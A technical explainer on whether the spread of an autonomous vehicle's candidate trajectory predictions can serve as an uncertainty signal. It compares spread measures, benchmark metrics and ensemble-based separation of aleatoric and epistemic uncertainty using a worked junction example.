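# Using the spread of predicted trajectories as an uncertainty signal in autonomous driving

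## Candidate trajectories and why their spread might signal uncertainty

Trajectory prediction estimates where a road user will be over the next few seconds, given its past positions and its surroundings. A self-driving car needs these estimates because it cannot observe other road users' intentions. Most current prediction models output several candidate trajectories, each a list of positions at future times. Researchers call this a multimodal trajectory prediction, where "multimodal" means several possible futures, not several kinds of sensor. Because the model already outputs several paths, anyone can measure how far they differ, and some driving systems use this spread as a sign of uncertainty. When the spread is large, the car computes more or drives more cautiously.

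The ego vehicle, the car that the system drives, might be approaching a junction without traffic lights, where its route goes straight on. Another car is coming the other way. It may go straight, brake, or turn across the ego vehicle's path, and its motion so far fits all three. The two cars will pass each other in their own lanes if the other car goes straight, but they may collide if it turns.

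### Where prediction sits in a driving system

Engineers have mostly built driving systems as a sequence of separate modules. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice to the DARPA Grand Challenges, American driverless-vehicle races that began in 2004. Perception finds and tracks the objects around the car. Prediction extends those tracks into the future, usually with the help of a detailed map. Planning chooses the car's path, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake. The planner needs prediction's forecasts to rule out paths that could end in a collision (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*).

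End-to-end planners shorten this sequence by using one neural network to turn sensor data into a path for the ego vehicle. Some also forecast the movements of other road users as an intermediate step. Some end-to-end planners produce several candidate paths. *V2X-WAM* (2026), for example, describes a planner that proposes a fixed number of ego paths in parallel and scores each one, because several manoeuvres may be feasible at an intersection.

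"Spread" can therefore mean disagreement among forecasts of what another agent will do (spread over agents) or among candidate plans for the ego vehicle (spread over ego plans). At the junction, the two tend to rise together. Because the oncoming car might turn, some drivers in the ego vehicle's place would slow down and others would carry on. A planner that learned from such drivers will propose both.

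The spread of forecasts for other vehicles can also differ from the spread of ego plans. If the ego vehicle's route turned off one street earlier, the forecasts for the oncoming car could be as wide as before, but the ego plans would still agree. Behind a slow vehicle on an open road, the ego plans spread because staying behind and overtaking are both reasonable, although nobody's behaviour is in doubt. *VADv2* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to motivate its planner. A wide spread over ego plans can therefore mean only that the car has a free choice, which is no reason for alarm.

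### What a predictor outputs

Public benchmarks have set the usual format. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, a model tested on the Waymo Open Dataset receives one second of past motion and predicts six paths over the next eight seconds. On Argoverse 2, another large collection of recorded traffic, it receives five seconds of past motion and predicts six paths over the next six seconds. Each path usually represents one mode, a distinct outcome such as turning or yielding, and has a mode probability, the weight the model assigns to it. The weights in a forecast sum to 1. For the oncoming car, a forecast might assign 0.6 to going straight, 0.1 to braking and 0.3 to turning.

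A diffusion model instead starts from random noise and refines it over several steps into a plausible trajectory. Fresh noise gives another trajectory. Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, draw 128 ego trajectories this way from every sensor frame, each with eight positions that cover two seconds. The samples carry no weights, so the share of samples that make a manoeuvre serves as its probability. If 40 of the 128 brake, for example, the probability of braking is about 0.3. Drawing many samples slows the system only slightly, because a graphics card processes them in parallel. Their system ran at 29.0 frames per second with 128 candidates and 29.8 with one. Neumeier, Roßberg and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Model for Multimodal Highway Trajectory Prediction via DDIM Sampling*, also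 sample many trajectories, then fit a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions) to reduce them to a short list of modes.

The planner of Jiang and colleagues instead keeps a fixed vocabulary of 4,096 ego paths from recorded driving and outputs a probability for each. Because only the probabilities change between scenes, any measure of spread that ignores them would return the same number in every scene.

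### Why one average path fails

In *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization*, Li, Balaci and colleagues (2026) predict a set of futures rather than a single path because the driver's intent may not be recoverable from the motion so far.

Suppose the oncoming car has just reached the junction and is equally likely to go straight or turn. Three seconds later it will be either 25 m further along its lane or, if it turns, 5 m along and 15 m to its left. If a model is trained to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and real positions, its best single prediction is the mean of the two outcomes, 15 m along and 7.5 m to the left. With lanes of ordinary width, that point is beyond the junction and off the road, where no driver would go. Training still favours it because its squared error is about 156 m² whichever way the driver goes, while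 a forecast that commits to either real outcome is exactly right half the time but has an average squared error of about 312 m².

Wang and colleagues report that single-path predictors typically average over manoeuvres, giving a path "halfway between a right turn and going straight". In a planner, the same defect affects how the car steers. Jiang and colleagues tested this by replacing the output stage of their planner with one that regresses a single path. On NAVSIM, a benchmark of real-world scenarios, the composite driving score fell from 90.6 to 89.4 in light traffic, and from 87.7 to 85.8 with more than ten moving road users within 20 m. Both drops are modest, but the larger one occurred in the heavier traffic, as one would expect from the argument.

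### How researchers score a set of candidates

Two distances underlie most of the scores. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance in metres between the predicted and the real position, averaged over all T time steps. The final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last step only:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŝₜ − sₜ‖  FDE = ‖ŝ_T − s_T‖

Here ŝₜ is the predicted position at step t and sₜ is the real one. For a set of K candidates, researchers compute the error of each and keep the smallest, which gives the best-of-K scores minADE and minFDE. *Recover to Predict* (2026) defines minADE as the smallest average error, while Wang and colleagues pick the candidate with the nearest endpoint and report its average error, so the same forecast can have a different minADE under each definition. The miss rate is the share of agents for which even the best candidate ends too far from the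 agent's real final position. A common limit is 2 m, though Waymo's limits vary with the agent's speed and with direction.

At the junction, the off-road average path has an FDE of 12.5 m whatever the driver does. A forecast that commits to going straight has an FDE of either 0 or 25 m, which also averages 12.5 m. Average FDE alone therefore does not distinguish the impossible path from the plausible one. A forecast with one candidate for each outcome has a minFDE of 0 and never misses. This is the argument for best-of-K scoring. *FlowATC* (2026), a paper on predicting aircraft paths, states that a single-path metric penalises a model that spreads its samples across modes, even when one sample matches the real path.

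The minimum ignores nearly everything else in the forecast. If the oncoming car turns, a model that gave the turn a probability of 0.02 gets the same minFDE as a model that gave it 0.9. The other five paths could run through buildings without affecting the score. Adding candidates can lower the minimum but never raise it, and *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) cautions that a model with enough samples can reach deceptively low errors.

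A developer who selects models by minFDE is partly selecting for models that spread their predicted trajectories widely, and the metric does not penalize that spread even where only one outcome is possible. Some of the spread may therefore come from the scoring, which would make it a less reliable signal of uncertainty.

Some scores do take the probabilities into account. Brier-minFDE adds (1 − p)² to the minFDE, where p is the probability of the best candidate. In the case above, the penalty is 0.96 for the model that gave the turn 0.02 and 0.01 for the model that gave it 0.9. Even the worst possible probability adds at most the equivalent of one metre of endpoint error. Waymo's motion prediction challenge ranks entries by soft mAP, which also takes the confidences into account, and uses miss rate as a secondary score.

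A recording contains only one real future per scene, not the others that could have happened. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) gives this as the reason good mode probabilities are so hard to learn. It reports that models often produce near-duplicate paths with scores that hardly differ. Six candidates may therefore represent only one outcome.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty remains however good the model is, because the same past can lead to different futures. At the junction, a driver who has given no sign of turning creates this kind of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues divide it into uncertainty about where a person wants to go and uncertainty about exactly how the person will move to get there. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better data could reduce it. Wang and colleagues give the example of a construction site whose layout was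 not in the training data.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what information the model receives. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible within a chosen modelling framework. For a predictor that receives only past positions, whether a car at the junction goes straight or left is pure chance, but a camera may settle the question by showing a flashing indicator. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to defining epistemic uncertainty by reducibility, since some gaps remain after any amount of extra data of the same sort and close only with data from elsewhere. For example, a million more hours of driving in one city will not teach a model the priority rules of another.

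Both kinds of uncertainty can widen a set of candidates, and the width does not show which kind is responsible. Sampling noise can also affect the spread. Wang and colleagues note that in models that sample, the random draws can make the predicted paths oscillate from one moment to the next. A spread computed from a few samples may therefore fluctuate even when nothing on the road has changed.

### From spread to decision

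The proposal is that a wide spread of candidate trajectories means the scene is hard or the model can't handle it reliably, so the car should compute more or take more care. Jiang and colleagues suggest one version, in which the probability of the chosen action determines whether the car switches to a conventional rule-based planner. Other systems call a larger and slower reasoning model.

Wintel and colleagues built the cautious version and tested it in simulation. They computed the variance of the planned speed across the 128 candidates and made the car brake whenever that variance exceeded a threshold. On the LAV benchmark, the rule raised the driving score by 1.7%. On Longest6, which has denser traffic, collisions fell from 1.1 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the driving score did not rise because the car ran out of time on more routes. These results are hard to interpret without knowing which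 step of the chain failed. The method works only if each of the following holds.

1. The measure must capture differences that matter. Two paths that both go straight at different speeds can end further apart than a path that goes straight and one that turns.
2. The cause must be identifiable. More computation cannot settle what the oncoming driver has not yet decided, though it might help with a strange road layout. Divergence can also be plain model error, which is why *MeanFuser* (2026) combines its measure of diversity among ego plans with a planning score.
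3. Spread must rise with prediction error, at least on average.
4. A given value must correspond to a known frequency of error, or a threshold chosen in one place will misfire in another. *ASSCG* (2026) warns that this calibration can be brittle in rare, interactive scenes.
5. The gate, the rule that turns the signal into a decision, must pick scenes where the answer could change the plan. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) tests for this by simulating several plausible versions of the scene.
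6. The extra computation must improve the plan. Rong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-Drive*, compared plans with and without explicit reasoning in 1,497 scenarios, and reasoning made 53.5% of them better and 46.5% worse.
7. Caution must prevent more harm than it causes. A car that brakes at every wide forecast obstructs the traffic behind it.
8. A narrow spread must mean that the forecast is reliable, and nothing in the chain guarantees this. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out that a model may be entirely certain about a wrong prediction. If all six candidates send the oncoming car straight on and it turns, the spread is small, the gate stays shut, and the ego vehicle drives into the junction at full speed.

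## Measuring the spread of a set of trajectories

Suppose a predictor produces four candidate trajectories for the oncoming car at the junction. Their endpoints, in metres ahead of the car and to its left, are (40, 0) if it goes straight on, (25, 0) if it brakes, (18, 12) if it turns left across the ego vehicle's path, and (20, −8) if it turns right. The mode probabilities are 0.5, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.05. A spread measure reduces these twelve numbers to one, which always loses some information. Some measures keep the distances and others keep only the probabilities, so they can rank two scenes differently by uncertainty.

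### Measures that use distance

The probability-weighted variance is the average squared distance of the endpoints from their mean. If candidate k ends at xₖ and has probability pₖ, then

x̄ = Σₖ pₖ xₖ  V = Σₖ pₖ ‖xₖ − x̄‖²

Here the mean endpoint is (30.5, 2.6) and V is 128.2 m². Its square root, the endpoint spread, is 11.3 m. The left turn has a quarter of the probability but contributes 61 m², nearly half of V. The calculation takes one pass over the candidates, so it adds negligible computation.

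The same formula works for whole paths if one computes V at every time step and averages the results. This detects the spread between paths that separate and meet again, such as two ways round a parked van, whose endpoint variance would be zero.

The weakness of variance is that it mixes up distance and probability. A forecast that assigns a probability of 0.95 to one endpoint and 0.05 to another 52 m away also has a spread of 11.3 m, even though it makes the first endpoint nearly certain.

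The mean pairwise distance is the expected distance between two candidates picked at random according to their probabilities:

D = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

D is 12.4 m for the oncoming car. It is only 4.9 m for the forecast with the remote 5% outcome, because D does not square the distances. An unweighted average over the six pairs gives 17.5 m for the oncoming car, since the unlikely right turn then counts as much as going straight. D takes more computation than V because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. There are 15 pairs among six candidates, 8,128 among 128 samples and about 8.4 million among the 4,096 paths of a fixed vocabulary, although the distances in a fixed vocabulary never change, so an engineer can compute them once.

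Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy*, multiply each squared distance by the probabilities of the two candidates, then add up over pairs and time steps. They treat the distance as a signal and 1/(pᵢpⱼ) as the variance of the noise on it, which makes each term a signal-to-noise ratio. But for probabilities that sum to 1,

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = 2V

So despite its name, their measure is a variance until they divide it by speed, as described below. Computing it takes only one pass over the candidates.

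### Measures that use only the probabilities

The entropy of the mode probabilities is

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

The entropy H is 0 when one mode has all the probability and ln K when K modes are equally likely. The oncoming car's forecast has an entropy of 1.16 nats, the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms. The effective number of modes is exp(H), which is the number of equally likely modes that would have the same entropy. For this forecast it is 3.2, less than four because the right turn is so unlikely.

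Computing H takes one logarithm per mode, but the calculation does not use the trajectories' positions. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026), which describes a model that predicts mixtures of futures, therefore treats exp(H) as a diagnostic of how the mixture uses its components and warns against reading it as a count of meaningful modes.

The effective number of modes also depends on how many modes the designer allowed. In *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), a model with two modes separated going straight from turning right at an intersection. On straight roads, extra modes split the straight path into several speeds. If the oncoming car's straight mode split into two modes of 0.25 each, ending at 39 m and 41 m, the effective number of modes would rise from 3.2 to 4.5, while the endpoint spread would stay at 11.3 m.

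Some papers use the same formula to check whether a model uses its modes at all. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) reports an effective mode count for a six-mode model of pedestrians in a Y-shaped corridor, computed from average mode probabilities over 1,000 held-out situations. The count was 1.84 without extra training terms to keep all the modes in use, and 5.90 in the final model. However, a model that put all its probability on one mode in each situation could also score close to six if that mode varied between situations. Measuring the ambiguity of one scene therefore requires computing the entropy for that scene alone.

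A cruder measure is the difference in probability between the two most likely modes, p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎, which is 0.25 for the oncoming car. When the difference is small, no mode is clearly the most likely, and some systems then run extra computation. This measure takes the least computation of all, but it doesn't distinguish two equally likely modes from six.

None of the probability measures works directly on a diffusion model's unweighted samples. The entropy of 128 equally weighted samples is ln 128, or 4.85 nats, in every scene unless the samples are first grouped into modes.

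### The full mixture

Many predictors also output a Gaussian around each candidate trajectory to express uncertainty about exactly where the car will be if it makes that manoeuvre. The forecast is then a Gaussian mixture with density p(y) = Σₖ pₖ N(y; μₖ, Σₖ), where mode k has probability pₖ, centre μₖ and covariance Σₖ.

The variance of such a mixture splits exactly into two parts. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, derive the split from the law of total variance:

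total variance = Σₖ pₖ tr(Σₖ) + Σₖ pₖ ‖μₖ − x̄‖²

The first sum is the within-mode part, the average variance around each candidate, where tr adds the variances in the two directions. The second sum is the between-mode part, which equals V. Both come from one run of the network, without sampling. If every mode of the oncoming car's forecast has a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction, the within-mode part is 2 m² and the between-mode part is 128.2 m², so almost all the variance comes from uncertainty about which manoeuvre the car will make.

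Choi and colleagues equate the between-mode part with epistemic uncertainty and the within-mode part with aleatoric uncertainty. That interpretation is wrong at the junction, where the distance between the modes reflects the driver's choice, which is aleatoric. It also conflicts with their own example of aleatoric uncertainty, a driver who could reasonably steer round an obstacle on either side, because a network that learned one mode for each side would put that variance between the modes. The formula is sound, but it only separates variance between modes from variance within them and doesn't show what causes either.

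Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024), in *Stochasticity in Motion*, argue that variance suits a forecast with a single Gaussian peak and is less suitable for one with several. They use the entropy of the whole mixture instead. It has no closed form, so they estimate it by drawing N samples yₙ from the forecast and averaging:

H(y) ≈ −(1/N) Σₙ ln p(yₙ)

If the predictor outputs only trajectories, a Gaussian mixture is fitted to their final positions before sampling. With several separately trained models, the same samples also give the mutual information, which can be used to separate the causes of uncertainty.

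With the 1 m blur, the mixture entropy at the junction is 4.00 nats, of which 1.16 come from the choice of mode and 2.84 from the blur. Estimating it from 100 samples gives a standard error of about 0.12 nats, and from 1,000 samples about 0.04. Each sample requires evaluating the density of every mode. Distelzweig and colleagues warn that their method may need too much memory and computation for real-time use, although much of this comes from running several models.

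Mixture entropy also misses some differences in spread, because moving the modes further apart has no effect once they no longer overlap. The left turn could end 15 m or 50 m from the other candidates and the entropy would still be 4.00. The zero point depends on the unit of length, so measuring in centimetres instead of metres would add 9.2 nats to every value.

Lu, Cui and colleagues measured total uncertainty this way in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Motion Prediction with Variational Bayesian Mixture*, using 22,498 test cases, of which 7,898 came from locations the model had never seen. If the measure responds to unfamiliar places, it should be higher there. It rose from 422.6 to 429.3 in highway merging and from 428.1 to 431.2 at roundabouts, but fell from 429.6 to 427.1 at intersections. They describe the differences as changes of 0.5% to 1.5%. Percentages mean little on a scale with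 an arbitrary zero, but the fall at intersections is harder to dismiss. Their model was, however, much faster than an ensemble (several separately trained models run on the same input), taking 51 ms on average against 1,590 ms.

### Why the measures disagree

The junction contrasts with the case of a car on an open road, for which the predictor outputs three equally probable candidates that end 39, 40 and 41 m straight ahead. The difference between these candidates would not matter for planning.

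| Measure | Junction | Open road | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint spread, √V | 11.3 m | 0.8 m | How far is the outcome likely to be from the average forecast? |
| Mean pairwise distance, D | 12.4 m | 0.9 m | How far apart are two likely outcomes? |
| Entropy of mode probabilities, H | 1.16 nats | 1.10 nats | How evenly is the probability divided among the modes? |
| Effective number of modes, exp(H) | 3.2 | 3.0 | How many equally likely modes would be as uncertain? |
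| Gap between the two likeliest modes | 0.25 | 0 | Is there a clear favourite? |
| Entropy of the full mixture, 1 m blur | 4.00 nats | 3.09 nats | How thinly is the probability spread over positions? |

The junction is about 14 times as uncertain as the open road when measured by endpoint spread. The two scenes are nearly equal in the entropy of their mode probabilities, and the open road is the more uncertain when measured by the gap, because the predictor gives similar probabilities to three paths that hardly differ. Mixture entropy ranks the scenes sensibly because the three modes on the open road overlap, so having three candidates instead of one adds only 0.25 nats to that scene's total of 3.09.

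The two measures disagree in the opposite direction for the forecast with a remote 5% outcome, which has the same spread as the junction forecast but an effective number of modes of only 1.2. A planner that has to leave room for the other car needs a distance, while an engineer checking whether the forecast favors one outcome needs the probabilities. Reporting one measure of each kind takes almost no extra computation. *Towards Defensive Autonomous Driving* (2021), for instance, computes the entropy of the mixture weights separately from the variance terms.

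### Horizon, speed and direction

Spread grows with the time horizon even when nothing is ambiguous. In the model of Lu and colleagues, the covariance of the endpoint is the sum of the covariances of all the steps before it, so it can only increase. A threshold set for one horizon therefore won't suit another. Averaging over the whole path gives a lower spread than measuring at the endpoint. If the four candidates separated at a steady rate, the root-mean-square spread would be 6.5 m over the whole path, compared with 11.3 m at the endpoint.

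Speed has a similar effect. If a car's speed is uncertain by 10%, its position after five seconds is uncertain by 2.5 m at 5 m/s and by 7.5 m at 15 m/s. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the squared distances at each time step by the expected movement during that step. They tried two other divisors, with thresholds tuned for each, on trajectory prediction in nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving. The minADE was 0.418 m with the expected movement per step, 0.429 m with the expected distance from the start at each step, and 0.660 m with the expected final distance. Dividing by the distance from the start at each step gave the best mean average precision, which takes the probabilities into account, so their choice is not clearly the best. Any such divisor approaches zero for a stationary car, so an implementation needs to set a minimum value for it.

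Their thresholds show that a raw spread value means little outside its own setting. For the first round of refinement, they used 0.8 on Waymo data with a five-second horizon and 30 to 40 on nuPlan with an eight-second horizon. They attribute the difference to the horizon, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the threshold was only 4.3 in another experiment on Waymo data with an eight-second horizon. Sampling rate could also contribute. Their formula, as written, sums over time steps and divides by the squared length of each step. Halving the interval therefore doubles the number of terms and quadruples each one, making the total about eight times larger for the same paths.

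Direction matters because an error along the road usually means the predicted speed is wrong, while a sideways error can mean the predicted lane is wrong. For the oncoming car, V splits into 95.8 m² along its heading and 32.4 m² across it, which correspond to spreads of 9.8 m and 5.7 m. On a bend, the axes should follow the lane. Wintel and colleagues use only the variance of planned speed, partly because speed affects the heading they calculate.

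*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the paper that introduced Waymo's motion dataset, offers a reasonable way to put the two directions on one scale. Its test for whether a prediction matches the real path allows a sideways error of 1 m at three seconds, 1.8 m at five and 3 m at eight, and twice as much along the road. The limits are smaller for slow agents. According to *ModeSeq* (2024), they are multiplied by 0.5 at speeds below 1.4 m/s, and the multiplier rises linearly to 1 at 11 m/s.

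If the oncoming car is travelling at 8 m/s and the endpoints are five seconds ahead, the limits are about 3.0 m along the road and 1.5 m sideways. The spread is 3.2 times the limit along the road and 3.75 times the limit sideways. The uncertainty is mostly about distance along the road when measured in metres, but slightly more about direction relative to Waymo's limits.

Another way to measure spread is to ignore distance along the road. *Goal-Directed Occupancy Prediction for Lane-Following Actors* (2020) counts the peaks in predicted likelihood along rings drawn at set distances from the car whose path is being predicted. For the oncoming car, a ring 20 m out would have three peaks, because the straight and braking trajectories cross it at the same point. This method counts routes regardless of how many candidates the model outputs, but it can't distinguish braking from driving on, so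 it is a poor guide to when the junction will be clear.

### Merging duplicate candidates

Near-duplicate paths like those on the open road are common, so *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (2019) proposes reporting the similarity of the predicted paths alongside the error. *Hierarchical Light Transformer Ensembles for Multimodal Trajectory Forecasting* (2024) adds that producing many modes and keeping the most confident ones can increase the duplication, since the most confident mode is likely to have duplicates. To avoid this, it trains the model with groups of modes and uses one forecast per group.

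A simpler fix is to filter the finished forecast. Lu and colleagues draw a circle around each candidate endpoint, keep the most likely candidate, and delete every other candidate whose circle overlaps the kept candidate's circle too much. They then repeat this with the remaining candidates. *PhysVarMix* (Li and Westerlund, 2025) keeps a candidate only if its endpoint is more than a minimum distance from every endpoint already selected. If the circles are the same size, their overlap depends only on the distance between their centres, so both methods apply the same test.

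Both papers use the procedure to pick a short list of trajectories. When the aim is to measure spread, the probabilities of the removed candidates should also be added to that of the candidate that replaces them. With a minimum distance of 3 m, the three open-road paths merge into one mode with probability 1, and the entropy drops from 1.10 to 0. The junction paths stay separate because their closest endpoints are 9.4 m apart. However, what counts as a different outcome now depends on the minimum distance, and a test on endpoints alone would merge the two ways round the parked van.

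Similarity-based diversity measures avoid this hard cut-off. *The Vendi Score* (2022) takes a matrix of similarities between n items, where identical items score 1 and unrelated items score 0, divides it by n, and computes the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. The result is an effective number of distinct items, in which a group of near-duplicates counts as little more than one. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) reports that computation time grows with the cube of n, so the score is easy to compute for six candidates but slow for thousands. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures that give more or less weight to rare items.

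### Comparing candidates by their predicted consequences

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Futures Are Enough?*, apply a measure of this kind to ego plans. Their planner, AMC-Drive, always outputs 32 candidates, and they define the effective multimodality of the set as

K_eff = (tr S)² / tr(S²) = K² / Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ²

where Sᵢⱼ is the affinity between candidates i and j, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If all the candidates are unrelated K_eff equals K, and if they are all identical it equals 1. The formula needs no eigenvalues, only the 496 pairs.

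For example, if Sᵢⱼ = exp(−(distance/5 m)²), where distance is measured between trajectory endpoints, K_eff is 1.1 for the open road and 4.0 for the junction. Replacing 5 m with 20 m lowers the junction's value to 2.2, so the choice of scale matters a great deal. The calculation does not use mode probabilities, so the improbable right turn counts in full.

K_eff depends on the sizes of the groups as well as their number. For M groups of identical candidates with no similarity between groups, K_eff is K² divided by the sum of the squared group sizes. Four groups of eight give 4, while one group of 29 and three single candidates give 1.2, although both sets contain four different plans. A planner with one candidate for an emergency stop and 31 for carrying on would have a K_eff close to 1. Liu and colleagues therefore do not treat K_eff as a count of real driving modes. They also show that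 sets with differently arranged similarities can have the same K_eff.

Their way of obtaining the affinities is new. They convert each candidate into a sequence of movements and feed it, together with the scene, to a frozen network that predicts an internal representation of what will follow. Two candidates are similar if their predicted representations are close. In principle, this can separate two plans a metre apart if one passes in front of a pedestrian and the other behind. However, in the implementation they document, the prediction uses only the first two movements, each lasting half a second, so plans that agree for one second and then diverge would count as identical.

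AMC-Drive gives mixed evidence that consequences are a better basis than geometry for comparing trajectories. On held-out pairs of candidates, it measured how well each kind of information distinguished related from unrelated pairs, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Geometry alone scored 0.892, the predicted representations alone 0.824, and the two together 0.901. The representations add a little to geometry, but AMC-Drive's affinity uses only the representations.

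During training, Liu and colleagues push the planner's K_eff, its number of effective futures, towards that of a reference set of trajectories for the same scene. On NAVSIM the original planner scored 91.7. Replacing its image-processing network with a frozen pretrained one raised the score to 93.5, but adding the K_eff target lowered it to 89.2. A term that concentrates the correction on candidates that are already similar raised it to 91.6, and a further term that stops the training from pulling distinct manoeuvres together raised it to 93.9. Most of the improvement over the original planner therefore came from the pretrained network, and the K_eff target lowered the score unless both other terms were added.

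The final score is the highest in their comparison by 0.1, and on NAVSIM's second version AMC-Drive scored 89.2, leading by 1.2 points. Adding the method to four other planners raised their NAVSIM scores by between 0.1 and 2.1. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, AMC-Drive scored 0.431 and a rival, WA-JEPA, scored 0.446, though on slightly different sets of scenes. These results concern training a better planner. Liu and colleagues did not vary the number of candidates or report K_eff by type of scene, so whether a high K_eff marks a difficult scene remains untested.

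### Combining several road users

A junction may have twenty road users, each with its own forecast. Zhang and colleagues measure the spread separately for each road user. They start from GameFormer, a model that refines its forecasts in rounds, each using the other road users' forecasts from the previous round. When a road user's spread falls below a threshold, they freeze its forecast and leave it out of later rounds. This cut the running time from 38.4 to 29.3 ms.

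A decision about the whole scene needs one number, but each of the usual ways to combine the agents' spreads has a different flaw. Suppose the oncoming car has a spread of 11.3 m and twenty other cars have spreads of 0.8 m each. The sum is 27.3 m, and more than half of it comes from cars whose forecasts are nearly certain, so the sum partly measures how busy the road is. The mean is 1.3 m, which obscures the large spread of the one car that matters. The maximum is 11.3 m, the oncoming car's spread, but a less relevant car, such as one on a side road behind the ego vehicle, would determine the maximum if its spread were 14 m.

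Adding entropies has a further problem, because agents react to one another. If two drivers reach a narrow gap and exactly one will give way, each has two equally likely modes and the separate entropies add up to 1.39 nats. The pair has only two possible outcomes, so its true entropy is 0.69. (Variances do not have this problem. The total variance of several agents' positions is the sum of their separate variances, however closely their movements are linked.)

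Such links are common. The Waymo paper compared forecasts for one agent before and after the model was given another agent's actual future. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, exceeded 10 for 48% of pairs in the ordinary data and 73% in data selected for interaction. A model that forecasts agents jointly gives the right entropy directly. In the same paper, a simple joint model also had a lower minADE for interacting vehicles at eight seconds than a version that treated them separately (3.81 m versus 4.16 m). Listing every combination of separate forecasts is impractical, because ten agents with six modes each have about 60 million combinations.

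Weighting agents by their relevance to the ego path addresses the problem of the car on the side road. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* explains that high uncertainty about a distant object may leave the planned trajectory unchanged, while a confident prediction near a critical area can still lead to an unsafe decision. A basic version of the weighting counts only agents with at least one candidate trajectory that comes close to the ego path when the ego vehicle would be there.

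The same idea can simplify the forecast of a single agent. Of the oncoming car's four modes, only the left turn crosses the ego path. Grouping the modes by whether they cross that path leaves two outcomes, conflict with probability 0.25 and no conflict with probability 0.75. The entropy falls from 1.16 to 0.56 nats because it no longer includes uncertainty about whether the other car will brake, turn right or drive straight on, which doesn't matter for the ego plan. This grouping holds only for the current ego plan, so the system has to recompute it whenever the plan changes.

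## Separating an ambiguous scene from an ignorant model

Suppose a predictor gives the oncoming car at the junction equal probabilities of going straight and of turning across the ego vehicle's path. Half the drivers there may really turn, in which case no model with the same inputs could do better. Or the training data may have contained too few junctions like this one, and the model's weights just happen to produce 0.5. The forecast is the same in both cases, so no measure of its spread can distinguish them. The distinction matters for a gate because extra computation is likely to help only in the second case.

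The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of models on the same data, varying the random starting weights and the order of the data. The models tend to agree except where the data leave the answer undetermined, so their disagreement is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

### Splitting the entropy of an ensemble

Take two models, A and B, and two outcomes, going straight and turning. Averaging their probabilities gives a pooled forecast.

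| Case | Turn probability (A, B) | Entropy of pooled forecast | Average entropy of A and B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| Certain of different outcomes | 0, 1 | 0.69 nats | 0 | 0.69 nats |
| Partial disagreement | 0.1, 0.5 | 0.61 nats | 0.51 nats | 0.10 nats |

The pooled forecast is 50/50, with the same entropy, whether each model predicts 50/50 or each puts all its probability on a different outcome. In the second case, model A's own forecast has no spread, so a gate that used only that forecast would not trigger.

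The last two columns come from an exact identity. Let pₘ(y) be the probability that member m of an ensemble of M models gives to outcome y, and let p̄(y) be the average over members. Then

H[p̄] = −Σ_y p̄(y) ln p̄(y) = −(1/M) Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) ln p̄(y)

Replacing ln p̄(y) with ln pₘ(y) − ln(pₘ(y)/p̄(y)) gives

H[p̄] = (1/M) Σₘ H[pₘ] + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄)

The first term is the expected entropy, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of each member from the pool. It equals the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, and it estimates epistemic uncertainty. It is zero only when all the members agree, and it cannot exceed ln M, so for an ensemble of three it is at most 1.10 nats, however strange the scene.

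The identity is exact, but calling its two terms aleatoric and epistemic is an interpretation. Ignorance can lead two models trained on the same data to both predict 50/50, and the formula then counts all of that ignorance as aleatoric. The models can also make the same wrong prediction with full confidence, which makes both terms zero. High mutual information is therefore good evidence of a gap in the training, but a low value is only weak evidence against one.

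### How ensembles perform on recorded traffic

For trajectories, the calculation needs one more step. The third mode of one predictor need not correspond to the third mode of another, so averaging mode probabilities by number would be meaningless. Distelzweig and colleagues compare distributions over final positions instead. They apply their sampling estimate of mixture entropy to each member and to the pooled forecast, using N samples in all, the same number from each member. The estimates are

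total ≈ −(1/N) Σₙ ln[(1/M) Σₘ pₘ(yₙ)]  aleatoric ≈ −(1/N) Σₘ Σₙ ln pₘ(yₙᵐ)

where yₙᵐ is a sample from member m. Subtracting the second from the first gives the epistemic part. Members that disagree about the route but agree about the endpoint add nothing to it.

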